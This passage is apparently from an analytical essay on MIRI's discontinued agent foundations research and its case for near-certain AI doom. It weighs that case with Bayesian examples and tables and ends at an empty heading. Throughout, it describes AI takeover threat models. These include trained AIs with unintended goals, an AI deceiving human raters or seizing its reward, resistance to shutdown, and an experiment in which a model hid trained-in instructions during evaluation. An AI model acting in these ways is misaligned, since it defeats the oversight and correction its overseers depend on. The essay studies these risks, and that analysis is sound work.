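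This explanation and the one Soares gave in 2020 both compare the speed of the research with the speed of AI, and neither describes the goal as impossible. A staff member gave a slightly different reason in the replies to the newsletter, which MIRI (2024) also posted on LessWrong. The staff member wrote that MIRI would go on sponsoring some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have "enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting it. The staff member still thought the world was better off for having such research. So besides the deadline, MIRI's leaders also judged that other technical work deserved the institute's support more.

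Demski, one of those who left, wrote that August, more bluntly than the newsletter, that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy. He had spent much of the first half of the year on the discussions that led to the decision. People inside and outside MIRI had told him to continue roughly the same research, and he did. His years of secret work had left him feeling somewhat burned out. There had always been an idea at MIRI that if the researchers came up with something good enough, "something would happen", but he had never been sure what.

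Another reader of the newsletter asked why an institute campaigning for a halt to AI development would not pay for the research that the halt was meant to allow, since a halt is useful only if people do something with the extra time. A supporter of the team drafted an open letter against the split, but after talking to the team's members concluded that they would be better off in an organization of their own, where they could raise money and set their agenda freely. No such organization appeared quickly. A network set up for several of the former staff won only small grants, and researchers kept applying for money individually.

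In December 2024 MIRI (2024) extended its judgment to the whole field. It wrote that technical research on building such AI safely, at MIRI and elsewhere, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster", and that a catastrophe on the scale of extinction was extremely likely without an international effort by governments to suspend the most advanced AI research. The institute had about $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, so lack of money was not why it closed the team. It was unsure whether the donors who had paid for its alignment research would also pay for campaigning.

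MIRI (2025) simplified its own history in its 2025 fundraiser, where it wrote that its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 had been technical research to make smarter-than-human AI possible without catastrophe. A year earlier, it had written that it spent about 2006 to 2012 mainly building communities of people concerned with the risks and with clear thinking.

Around the same time, a MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said its ideas had become basic to how people in the field discuss agency. The employee thought the large research push that MIRI made around 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. MIRI kept the agent foundations team for three and a half years after announcing that the engineering programme had largely failed.

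One reader of *What Just Happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment, criticised MIRI for having planned for years to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team. Another reader doubted that this was still the plan by 2016, and replied that in any case it was the kind of plan that "failed gracefully", because its first step was to solve agent foundations. This is a fair defence of the plan's safety, since MIRI stopped before it had built anything that could do harm. The attempt used up money and the working years of a few dozen people at most.

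### What the leaders propose instead

In *Time*, Yudkowsky proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on new large training runs, enforced by governments under an international agreement. MIRI considers this the minimum needed. If governments are not yet willing, it wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field at short notice. The halt would last until humanity understood the technology far better and could keep it out of reckless hands.

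Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect people as they are now to reach that understanding. Both believe humanity should stop attempting technical alignment at its current level of intelligence, make people smarter, for example by copying human minds into computers, and leave the problem to them. Soares also thinks this would be easier for regulators, because it would be very hard for an official to tell when AI research had become safe to resume, whereas enhancing human intelligence is far less risky and its success is much easier to recognise. Others at MIRI vary in how hopeful they are about this.

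This plan postpones the original goal but doesn't abandon it. Soares has written that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, and the plan assumes that a sufficiently clever group of people could align one. But one reader of the 2024 newsletter worried that people with enhanced minds might need aligning themselves, since humans often look down on those less intelligent than they are, and hoped that researchers would look for genes for altruism as well as intelligence.

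## Which premises of the case for near-certain doom depend on the failed research?

Three main texts set out the case for near-certain doom. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a forum post of 43 numbered points, which he introduced as a poorly organised list of rants. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) is a more orderly essay, written mostly by Rob Bensinger and reviewed by Soares and Yudkowsky. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, it gives the basic reasons why AI is dangerous, tells a fictional story of how a disaster might happen, and ends with what to do about it.

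Yudkowsky's case for near-certain doom does not rest on the argument that only a proof could make superintelligence safe and that nobody can produce one. He ruled this argument out at the start of his list, where he explained that by calling alignment lethally difficult he did not mean "provable" alignment, or certainty that an AI would not kill everyone. He would accept an AI that carried out one enormous and useful task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. In 2013 MIRI had written that an AI without a proof of correctness definitely would not work. By 2022 Yudkowsky was asking only for a significant chance of any survivors, and he still thought that nobody was on course to provide it.

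He also denied that the problem was impossible, writing that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His example of what the book might contain was a practical trick rather than a theorem. For decades most neural networks used a complicated function to set how strongly each unit responds, until researchers found that a much simpler function, which returns the larger of its input and zero, works far better.

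The texts arrange their points differently, but between them they use six premises:

1. Superintelligence is coming soon.
2. Training will give it goals that nobody chose.
3. The first serious failure will be final.
4. No known method prevents such a failure.
5. Nobody will find a method in time.
6. Nobody will stop.

The book's central claim depends only on the premises about goals, final failure and the lack of a known method, not on all six. The claim, which the forum essay *IABIED Book Review* quotes in full, is that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. It gives no date and leaves open whether governments will step in or someone will find better techniques first. MIRI made much the same claim in its essay and then a stronger one, with its research leaders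 putting the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively. This stronger claim is a forecast, so it also depends on how soon superintelligence arrives and whether anyone finds a method before then.

### Soon, and with nobody stopping

MIRI wrote in 2025 that it would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. It argued from recent progress and from hardware. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and giving an AI ten times as much computing power is sometimes just a matter of connecting ten times as many chips. Human brains were harder to scale up, because a bigger brain needs a wider birth canal, and a much wider one would make walking difficult. This argument doesn't depend on MIRI's mathematics. If anything, MIRI's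 forecasts influenced its research, since a shorter estimate of the time left was one reason it changed that research in 2017.

The case also no longer depends on an AI rewriting itself, which was the main worry behind the tiling research. MIRI still expects AI to speed up its own improvement, but by late 2021 Yudkowsky could imagine companies taking a system past human level simply by adding computing power. He said he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little clever design this seemed to require.

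In 2022 Yudkowsky thought people could not simply decide against building superintelligence. Suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods, so he expected that within two years of one group being able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. A careful leader would therefore need an AI strong enough to stop everyone else, and he argued that no AI weak enough to be harmless could do that. MIRI has since put more hope in governments, and in 2025 it wrote that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe. In the newer texts, "nobody will stop" is therefore more a condition of the forecast than a prediction. The evidence for it concerns companies, states and chips, and would be no weaker if MIRI's theorists had succeeded.

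### Goals that nobody chose

Most of the technical argument concerns gradient descent, which lets developers select only for behaviour. An AI could behave well because it shares their aims or because it is being observed. Yudkowsky wrote that there is no general method for putting a chosen property inside a network or confirming that it is there. MIRI describes this by saying that engineers "grow" AIs rather than design them.

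He and MIRI rely heavily on a comparison with evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes but left them caring about many other things. A taste for sugar and fat once led people to nourishing food, but now that they can manufacture junk food, the same taste often makes them ill. MIRI expects training to work similarly. It grants that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but argues that both find the simplest solution that is good enough and then build on it. An AI would therefore pick up rough stand-ins for the goal its makers intended, and these would diverge from that goal as the AI grew more capable.

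Yudkowsky also argued that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations more easily than good goals will. If an AI has a false belief about how bridges stand up, its bridges fall down and training corrects the belief. Training does not correct a goal that fits every training case but goes wrong elsewhere. Human ratings do not solve this problem, because raters make predictable mistakes. An AI that learns exactly what earns a high rating will also learn which errors the raters miss, and a powerful one could get high ratings by deceiving the raters or taking their place.

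All of this has to hold under conditions that nobody can test in advance. Developers can safely train an AI only while it is too weak to do great harm, but its good behaviour has to last once it is strong. MIRI compares testing for this to giving a candidate for high office power in a board game, where he knows you are watching, to see whether he would abuse real power.

Evolution is a single case, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, and he expected readers to object that gradient descent passes far more information to a network than natural selection passes to a genome. He replied that evolution is still the only known case in which a search process has produced general intelligence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose own work in AI has drawn the same warnings, complain that the book offers vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies instead of evidence. MIRI's essay does cite some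 experiments, including one published by Anthropic in January 2024 in which a model kept secret instructions hidden while researchers evaluated it. But the researchers had trained those instructions in, so the experiment shows that a model can hide a goal, not that ordinary training produces a hidden one.

This dispute is about how trained networks turn out, and neither side needs Löb's theorem or logical induction to argue it. The closest link to MIRI's theory is Yudkowsky's point that no webcam picture guarantees that the world behind it is safe, so an AI that learns to produce the right picture has not thereby learned to produce the right world. This is also the central difficulty in the diamond problem. The theorists worked out an especially clean version of it, but the basic idea doesn't require their theory and is familiar from students who cheat on exams.

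### A failure that nobody can undo

Yudkowsky wrote that practically all the danger comes from having to succeed on the first critical try, meaning the first time an AI is strong enough to kill everyone if its makers have got it wrong. He thought that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed. There is a separate dispute over whether there is only one such try or a series of smaller failures to learn from.

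The claim that a failure would be final depends on what a superintelligence could do and what it would want. MIRI's lower estimate of its abilities is a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people, and so do about two hundred years of thinking every week. Such an AI would have reasons to remove humanity whatever its goal was, because people use resources it could put to other uses and might build a rival. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review by someone who agrees with about half of what Yudkowsky and Soares say, lists the ability to destroy humanity first among three premises that their book argues at length. The reviewer thinks two other premises are just as important but barely argued.

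Two premises that Yudkowsky's list needs are older than the research that failed. He did not defend them there but assumed readers already accepted that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and that most goals give an AI reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. He had held the gist of both ideas for many years. The 2010 paper he wrote with Shulman and others already described an AI that destroys people out of indifference, three years before MIRI made mathematics its main focus.

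The old argument for proof also addressed a different failure, in which an AI accidentally loses good goals. In the newer case for near-certain doom, the AI's goals are wrong from the beginning, and a single failure is enough to cause it.

### No method now

Many people outside MIRI accept that no known method would reliably align a superintelligence, and MIRI's essay relies mainly on their statements to support this claim. In July 2023 OpenAI wrote that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence", because they depend on people being able to supervise the AI. It set up a team to find new ones and disbanded it ten months later, after mass resignations. MIRI also quotes two researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks, one at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind, on how little anyone understands about them. The book's eleventh chapter, "An Alchemy, Not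 a Science", covers the same subject. Its online *Resources for Chapter 11* address questions such as how ready AI companies are to align a superintelligence and whether they can get AI to solve the problem for them.

Yudkowsky cites the failed mathematics directly in one of his 43 points. He wrote that MIRI, in its shutdown button research, "tried and failed to find a coherent formula" for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown itself. He sees only two ways to make a superintelligence safe: it wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, which he thinks is far too complicated to get right the first time, or it wants something else but accepts correction. The missing formula is part of his evidence that the second way won't work either.

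The mathematics supports the claim that an AI would resist shutdown by showing that the obvious fixes fail even on paper, at least for an agent that maximises a single score, but the main argument does not depend on it. Yudkowsky mainly argues that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stay on, since it cannot fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off. He thinks training it to accept shutdown anyway would be like training a system that understands arithmetic to answer 555 whenever someone asks for 222 plus 222. It might give that answer in training, but the rest of its arithmetic would work against that answer in new cases.

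### None in time

MIRI's own experience matters most for the prediction that nobody will find a method in time. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI counted its own research among the efforts that had made little progress. Its 2025 essay mentions the institute's two decades of work on the problem before giving its view of the whole field. On its "About MIRI" page, the institute says more bluntly that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency" and that the alignment problem is not on track to be solved.

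But these texts devote far more space to other people's work. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that almost everyone in AI safety was there to tackle problems on which they could appear to succeed, that a billion dollars more would produce mostly noise, and that nobody had a plan. MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would help, because people would have strong incentives to oversell their proposals and too few experts could identify a sound one. It thinks the work could easily take several generations. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes a post from April Fool's Day 2022 in which Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that it was obvious by then that humanity was not going to solve alignment "or even try very hard".

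The premise has two supports, MIRI's own failure and its low opinion of everyone else's research, and they are not independent. MIRI thinks that the field cannot tell real progress from false progress. If that is right, an outsider cannot easily check MIRI's verdict and has to decide whether to trust the people giving it. Much of their claim to expertise comes from years of work on the problem, including work that did not succeed. Yudkowsky did not present his pessimism as a lesson of that work. He wrote that he had figured out the difficulties "using the null string as input", a programmer's way of saying that he had needed no prompting. People's accounts of where their beliefs came from are not very reliable, but this one does not support the idea that the failed research convinced him.

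MIRI's recommendations depend a good deal on the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time. In the discussion under the 2024 update, someone answering for MIRI wrote that they were comfortable relying on this premise, and that without it they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention". An international halt is a drastic remedy, and it is harder to justify if researchers are likely to solve the problem while companies continue developing AI.

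### If the theory had succeeded

If MIRI had solved the problems on its list, it would have a theorem showing how a realistic agent can trust its successors, a formula for an agent that shuts down on command, and a program that would reliably make diamonds. If companies still made AI by gradient descent, then to use any of these results they would have to train a network that meets its conditions and check that it does. According to Yudkowsky, nobody knows how to do either. He argued that even training on an exact and simple target does not produce a system that pursues that target, so a perfect formula for the goal would not be enough.

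He made a related point in late 2021, in reply to someone optimistic about proof. You can prove limits on the rounding errors in a network's arithmetic, but the danger does not come from those errors, and such a proof does not show what the network is trying to do in the outside world.

The arguments about training, speed and the finality of failure would therefore hold almost unchanged. The argument about shutdown would be somewhat weaker, because a working formula would show that an agent can be both capable and correctable, and would give engineers a definite property to train for and look for. They would still need that property to last in an AI far stronger than any they had tested.

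A theory that connected an AI's behavior in training to its behavior when it has a real chance to seize power would change much more, because it would directly answer the argument about goals. MIRI raises this possibility in its essay, but thinks the field is nowhere near having such a theory, and neither tiling nor logical induction was one. MIRI also says the decisive test of such a theory could happen only once, on an AI that really could take over.

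If the 2017 programme had found its replacement for gradient descent and companies had adopted it, the arguments about training would no longer have applied. But Soares never expected the replacement to compete on speed or cost, so a company in a race would have been tempted to stay with gradient descent. Success would have helped most if companies had also been willing to slow down.

### If the programme had never existed

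If MIRI had never done any of this research, Yudkowsky's list would lose the sentence about the shutdown formula. MIRI could not cite its own lack of progress, or claim long technical experience when judging other people's proposals. Nearly everything else in the case for near-certain doom would remain, including the comparison with evolution, the problem of fallible raters, the speed of computers and OpenAI's statement about its own methods.

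Without the failed research, the case for near-certain doom would still lose more than a few sentences. Capable people worked for years on a well-defined problem without solving it, which is some evidence that related problems are hard, and the case would otherwise rest more on argument alone. It might also lack some of its vocabulary. MIRI's essay explains its worry about goals by distinguishing between choosing the right goal for an AI and getting any particular goal into it at all, a distinction that former MIRI researcher Hubinger drew with others.

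Estimates from people with other backgrounds show roughly how much alarm would remain without the failed research. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, has suggested that a reasonable figure to give governments is a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within twenty years, and on another occasion said he thought the risk was above 50%. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on aligning superintelligence, put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of extinction somewhere between 10% and 90%. These estimates are very high for such an outcome, and neither man got them from a failed search for proofs, but they are lower or far less certain than MIRI's. MIRI's experience alone can't explain the difference, since opinions inside MIRI also vary.

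### What one premise is worth

Some made-up numbers show how much the chance of doom can depend on the premise that draws most on MIRI's experience. Suppose that superintelligence is coming soon and nobody stops it. Doom then follows if training produces goals that nobody chose, the first serious failure is final, no existing method prevents it, and nobody finds a new one in time. If each of these four premises has a 98% chance of being true, assuming that the ones before it hold, the chance of doom is about 92%, which happens to be close to what MIRI's leaders believe. The table changes only the chance that nobody finds a new method in time and keeps the other three at 98%.

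| Chance that nobody finds a method in time | Resulting chance of doom |
|---|---|
| 98% | 92% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 30% | 28% |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates. A person who accepted every other part of the case but gave researchers a 40% chance of success would put the odds of doom near even, which is alarming but not near-certain. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a forum reply to the book, grants that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects the view, which it attributes to Yudkowsky, that one is more than 98% likely. To reach 98% with four steps, each would have to be about 99.5% certain.

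Yudkowsky and Soares would say that this kind of calculation wrongly treats doom as the unlikely result of a long chain of events, because doom happens by default unless everything goes right. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives the book's claim in this form, as the one easy prediction about an otherwise unpredictable future. MIRI's essay compares the future to a lottery in which most tickets lose, so not knowing which ticket you hold does not make your chance of winning 50%.

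Their way of calculating gives a very different result. Suppose that people survive only if someone finds a method, it works the first time, the leading company uses it, and every other company either uses it or stays out. If each requirement has a 50% chance of being met once the earlier ones are, people survive only about 6% of the time. Making it certain that someone finds a method raises this only to 12.5%, because the other three requirements remain.

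The two calculations differ in what happens after somebody finds a method. In the table, everyone is then safe. If the other three requirements still have to be met at even odds, the table's 56% rises to about 89%. The result therefore depends as much on how much remains to be done after a method is found as on the chance of finding one.

Yudkowsky wrote in his list that a project able to make an AI less than roughly certain to kill everybody could probably get the risk below 5% with only slightly more effort. On that view, a working method would remove most of the danger from the project that had it, so the case for near-certain doom depends heavily on the prediction that nobody will find one. But he also expected other groups to build their own AI soon afterwards, so one safe project would not be enough unless it could stop the others.

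The reply about defaults also depends on the argument about training. The lottery comparison is fair if training picks an AI's goals more or less at random from all possible goals, most of which leave no room for people. But developers train for helpful behaviour and discard systems that behave badly, and if this shapes goals even roughly as intended, a good outcome is much more likely than the comparison implies. MIRI answers that training produces stand-ins for the intended goal, which diverge from it once the AI is far more capable. So the claim that doom is the default depends on a disputed prediction about gradient descent, which MIRI's theorems barely address.

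## What does the failure show about how hard alignment is?

MIRI tried for years to find a way to keep an AI's goals fixed and its behaviour correctable, and did not find one. That is some evidence that alignment is hard, but how much depends on how likely MIRI was to solve the problem if it were solvable.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence comes in. To illustrate it with made-up numbers, suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that alignment is solvable in the time available and a 50% chance that it is too hard for anyone to solve in that time by any route. MIRI was bound to fail if alignment is too hard, but it might also have failed if alignment is solvable, because it was a small team that explored only a few ideas.

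If a reader starts with a 50% probability that alignment is too hard, then it is too hard in 500 of 1,000 worlds like ours, and MIRI fails in all 500. In the other 500 it is solvable, but if a small team on one route still fails 80% of the time, MIRI fails in 400 of them. Alignment is then too hard in 500 of the 900 worlds where MIRI fails, so the failure should raise the reader's probability from 50% to about 56%. If such a team would fail only 30% of the time on a solvable problem, MIRI fails in 150 of the second 500 worlds, and the probability rises to 500 out of 650, or about 77%.

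| Chance that the team fails even if alignment is solvable | "Too hard" after the failure, starting from 20% | "Too hard" after the failure, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 21% | 51% |
| 80% | 24% | 56% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 30% | 45% | 77% |
| 5% | 83% | 95% |

A single failure rarely justifies near-certainty. To go from even odds to 98% on this evidence alone, a reader would have to believe that MIRI had a 98% chance of solving the problem if anyone could.

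In a 2013 LessWrong discussion titled *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, people argued over whether that estimate was justified. One participant expected MIRI to make progress but not to succeed, because it had only one chance to get the answer right and was racing against researchers with an easier task. A defender replied that very few people were working on the problem, so each additional person's effort counted for more.

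Anyone who gave MIRI a medium chance of success should have learned more from its failure than the doubters did. Suppose someone gave MIRI a 40% chance overall and thought alignment was as likely to be solvable as not. They must have expected MIRI to succeed 80% of the time if the problem was solvable, so the failure should raise their probability that it is unsolvable from 50% to about 83%. The people who trusted MIRI's abilities most therefore have the most reason to become pessimistic, which may explain part of the gap between opinion inside and outside the institute. But they also have reason to think they overrated MIRI. When Soares announced the failure of the 2017 programme, he could not tell whether the team had done the work badly, the field was too difficult or the theory was flawed.

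The example also assumes that MIRI could not have solved its problems in a world where alignment is too hard. But it might have proved a realistic tiling theorem, for instance, while companies went on training networks that such theorems don't describe. If MIRI had a 20% chance of solving its problems in a solvable world and a 10% chance in one where alignment is too hard, its failure raises the probability that alignment is too hard only from 50% to 53%.

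### Did the models resemble real AI?

The failure shows little about how hard alignment is if MIRI's mathematical models had little to do with the AI that people would build, as critics had been saying since at least 2010.

Ben Goertzel, who had been the institute's director of research, objected that year that proofs are about mathematical computers, while real computers are physical objects. People have to interpret what a physical computer does through the laws of physics, and physicists sometimes revise those laws, so a proof that an AI is safe might lose its relevance. Defenders of the institute answered that Yudkowsky wanted proof mainly for an AI's changes to its own code. That answers part of the objection, because a chip that multiplies correctly will keep doing so whatever physicists discover. Goertzel's point has more force for goals about the outside world. MIRI's own theorists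 worked on this problem, asking what an AI with a goal about carbon atoms should do when it learns that atoms have parts.

Karnofsky raised a different doubt about the model in 2012, when he suggested that an AI could give advice like a map program. If the first powerful AI only answered questions, a theory of agents that pursue goals and build successors might never apply to it. Yudkowsky replied in 2013 that the research would be just as relevant to an adviser that made plans. This is plausible for the problem of stating what a good plan is, but less plausible for tiling, since an adviser doesn't have to build anything.

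Jonah Sinick, who compared a self-improving AI to the Chinese economy, gave the fullest version of the argument. He pointed out that humans are the only known example of general intelligence. His best guess, held without much confidence, was that the first general AI would, like a human mind, consist of many interacting specialised parts and have no mathematically defined goal. He agreed that such a system's goals might be dangerous and might drift. But he thought preventing this would take completely different measures from the ones MIRI was studying, just as nobody uses theorems to keep a person's values steady.

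Sinick also doubted that anyone could choose the right model without experiments. He argued that the first bridge builders faced trillions of possible combinations of materials and designs, most of which would have produced bridges that fell down. They made progress because one test could show that a material was too weak for any design, ruling out a huge number of combinations at once. He thought general relativity was one of the very few successful theories developed without much experiment.

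Yudkowsky answered that the same reasoning would prove that sixty years of AI research had achieved nothing, since every new program differs from the last. Ideas carry over from one program to another, he wrote, so researchers can make progress without first guessing the one correct design. His example was AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly intelligent agent with unlimited computing power. Nobody can run AIXI, but he could still say exactly what was wrong with it, including that such an agent would seize control of whatever gives it its reward. In reply to Sinick's point about humans, he noted that some early flying machines had feathers and beaks and did not fly well.

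He was less persuasive about where the field was going. He wondered whether Sinick expected a safe AI to rest on principles wholly unlike decision theory, a belief he called "visibly stupid" and said someone might pick up from popular books about the "wonderful chaos of neural networks". Companies have since built their most capable systems out of neural networks, without anyone writing down a goal for them. Sinick was right that the first candidates for general AI would not be built around a formal goal, though his picture of specialised parts was not quite right.

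People at MIRI differed in how committed they were to its picture of AI. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser guessed that machine learning was the quickest route to general AI. He said that Yudkowsky's expectations were concentrated on particular developments, while his own were more spread out.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's papers with help from outside academics. It concluded, while stating considerable uncertainty, that MIRI had made limited progress on its research agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It still gave MIRI $500,000. MIRI's best response to this criticism was its next result, logical induction, published that September. An outstanding machine-learning researcher reviewed that paper very favourably, and partly for this reason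 Open Philanthropy made a much larger grant the following year, although most of its advisers remained sceptical.

If Yudkowsky is right that ideas carry over between designs, obstacles may carry over too, and the failure would then be some evidence about real AI. The Löbian obstacle may not apply to today's systems, because no company has built an agent that acts only on proofs. The shutdown results may not apply either, because trained networks may not maximise a single score. The diamond problem seems the most general, because any system with aims in the outside world must connect those aims to its own picture of that world. The failure to solve it is therefore the strongest evidence of the three about today's AI, and the trouble with Löb's theorem is the weakest.

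### Few people with similar ideas

Many independent failed attempts are stronger evidence than one that a problem is unsolvable. Suppose ten teams try different routes, and each would fail 80% of the time on a solvable problem. All ten would then fail on a solvable problem only about 11% of the time, so their failure should raise a reader's belief that the problem is unsolvable from 50% to about 90%. But if all ten start from the same ideas and so succeed or fail together, their failures count as one, and the reader's belief should rise only to 56%.

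A reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy update thought the real situation was close to the second case. The reader guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever started their own line of attack on alignment, and that many of them shared basic assumptions. The reader compared them to the physicists of the late 1800s, who spent decades looking for the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the ideas of special relativity, but they kept the old notions of space and time even after Einstein published the theory. People who share a mistaken concept can think progress is impossible when it is only hard, and it may then come suddenly. The reader suspected that MIRI was treating its own concepts as the right ones and concluding too quickly that further work was doomed.

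The comparison shows that a field can be stuck for a bad reason, but not how often this happens, because people remember the problems that an Einstein solved and forget the ones nobody solved. MIRI partly anticipated the point in the update, where it wrote that a breakthrough, if one comes, will probably come from an unexpected direction, and that giving up would be a mistake. But it thought it would also be a mistake to pile up optimistic assumptions and end up reasoning about a world that is not the real one. MIRI and this reader agree that an outsider might find the answer, but disagree about how likely that is.

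Another participant in that discussion, apparently Wei Dai, had argued since 2004 against the institute's plan to build a Friendly AI. He wrote that in 2011 and at other times he had thought the institute overconfident that it could quickly solve both AI and alignment, and that it was now "probably overconfident again", this time about how hard alignment is. He estimated a 50% chance of losing most of the future's value because alignment fails and, if it succeeds, a 50% chance of losing that value some other way. He thought the total risk, about 75%, was more than enough to justify a pause in AI development. Someone answering for MIRI agreed with a remark that the institute should say what it believes, and that if alignment turns out to be easier than it claimed, people should trust it less on other subjects too.

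Secrecy makes it harder still to judge how likely the team was to succeed. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a forum post, complains that in some research areas nobody outside MIRI really knows what its staff tried or how it failed. The mathematical work is mostly public, so outsiders can see that the shutdown problem is hard and why. They cannot examine the 2017 programme in the same way, so its failure should change their minds less.

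Paul Christiano, who helped find the reflection principle of 2013 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, has argued most directly that MIRI's record is weak evidence about how hard alignment is. In June 2022 he wrote *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to the 43 points Yudkowsky had published that month. He thought Yudkowsky's confidence that alignment is so difficult was "based largely on his own experiences working on the problem". Christiano wrote that society had spent very little effort on alignment, and that MIRI would probably be unable to solve, or even make significant progress on, most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely.

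Anyone who agrees with that is near the top row of the table, where the failure moves the probability by a point or two. Christiano concluded that people mostly do not know how hard alignment is. He thought it may well be very hard, and that humanity may well fail at it even if it is easy. He also wrote that MIRI's failure to find a shutdown formula, which Yudkowsky had cited, "is not much evidence that corrigibility is 'unworkable'".

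Christiano also argued that showing a line of research is hopeless requires showing that every version of it will fail, including versions nobody has thought of yet. He thought Yudkowsky tended to write off a whole approach because one version had not worked right away. He observed that Yudkowsky accepts much more readily that a future AI will find an unforeseen way to cause trouble than that future researchers will find an unforeseen way to prevent it. This criticism applies less to the shutdown research, because its results count against a large family of designs.

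Christiano cited two of Yudkowsky's past predictions as signs that he misjudges how research works. Yudkowsky had bet that physicists were wrong about the Higgs boson, which they then found. He had also expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. The second prediction is relevant to the failure because MIRI's original plan made sense only if a small group could build AI first.

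Yudkowsky says his confidence did not come from the failed research. If he is right, Christiano's point about MIRI's limited experience does not undermine that confidence, which rests on the arguments about training. Christiano thought many of those arguments were roughly right but too loose to support a conclusion several steps away. He objected in particular to the reasoning about how a trained system behaves in situations unlike its training. He expected that researchers could learn a lot about this in advance, but said that they mostly do not know yet.

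### A plan that critics expected to fail

Some people predicted the failure for reasons that had little to do with how hard alignment is. Dai argued in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013) that a team building a Friendly AI would need complete and correct answers to many different philosophical problems. He thought it very unlikely that any team would have them, judging by how past attempts to solve philosophical problems had gone. He asked readers what other past projects might make a fairer comparison.

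Two earlier sceptics made a similar estimate in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*. For the sake of argument, they gave the provable route a 10% chance of complete safety, and preferred a rough method with a 40% chance of giving 40% safety. The expected safety is 10% for the first and 16% for the second. Yudkowsky replied that the rough method's real chance was almost nil. The sceptics' answer to such claims was that an intuitive estimate of 99% usually means 70%. Whoever was right about rough methods, someone who gave MIRI a 10% chance of solving a solvable problem should raise their probability that the problem is unsolvable only from 50% to 53% after MIRI failed.

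Dai went further in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). He accepted that new evidence about the difficulty of alignment was the main reason why MIRI gave up its plan to build a Friendly AI. But he argued that the plan was a bad one from the start, and that people could have known this even if alignment had turned out to be easy. He gave five reasons:

- MIRI was relying on its own new theory of what makes things right or wrong.
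- A small team would probably miss some of the hidden safety problems, and could never be justifiably confident that it had found them all.
- Success would have given a few people the power to change or destroy the world.
- Most of the world would not have agreed to this if anyone had asked.
- The plan encouraged others, including the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and made it harder for anyone calling for a pause to be heard.

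The last three reasons concern whether the plan was wise or fair, not whether the mathematics could have worked. The second reason does affect what the failure shows. Dai argued that a careful team would never have been sure enough of its AI to switch it on. If so, a careful MIRI would have ended up without a Friendly AI whether alignment was easy or hard, so MIRI's lack of one is very weak evidence of how hard alignment is. The failure to solve particular mathematical problems is separate evidence, which Dai's argument doesn't affect.

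Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, defended the old plan in the discussion, partly as devil's advocate. He thought most of Dai's objections apply to anyone who builds a superintelligence, including a large international project, which would also have to invent its own ethics and would probably miss hidden problems. As he understood it, MIRI had never called its plan good, only less bad than the alternatives. He also doubted that the plan had done much to start the race, because DeepMind took a very different technical direction and, he guessed, its founders regarded MIRI as a safety group with no real chance of building powerful AI.

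Another participant, Habryka, at first doubted that MIRI had seriously meant to build a Friendly AI itself, at least in the decade he had known its researchers, but rereading the old debates made him more willing to believe it. He recalled a prediction made about fourteen years earlier by Carl Shulman, a co-author of the institute's 2010 paper. Shulman expected that a small team with very high standards of proof could recognise its limits and abandon a design it could not show to be safe, and he thought this was one of the main reasons to have such a team. Habryka believed that MIRI had done roughly that. If the team existed partly so that it could stop, it was likely to stop in many cases where alignment is difficult but still possible.

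*Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* includes an early statement in which Yudkowsky did "not assign strong confidence" to the idea that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancing human intelligence. He wrote that he might change jobs if an easier and safer way turned up. He and Soares now favour enhancing human intelligence first, so the failure moved him towards an option he had always kept open.

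In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee said the institute suits donors who expect "high variance and lots of stuff that doesn't pan out". An organisation that deliberately picks long shots should expect most of them to fail, so each failure is weaker evidence about the whole field.

### Reasons to give the failure more weight

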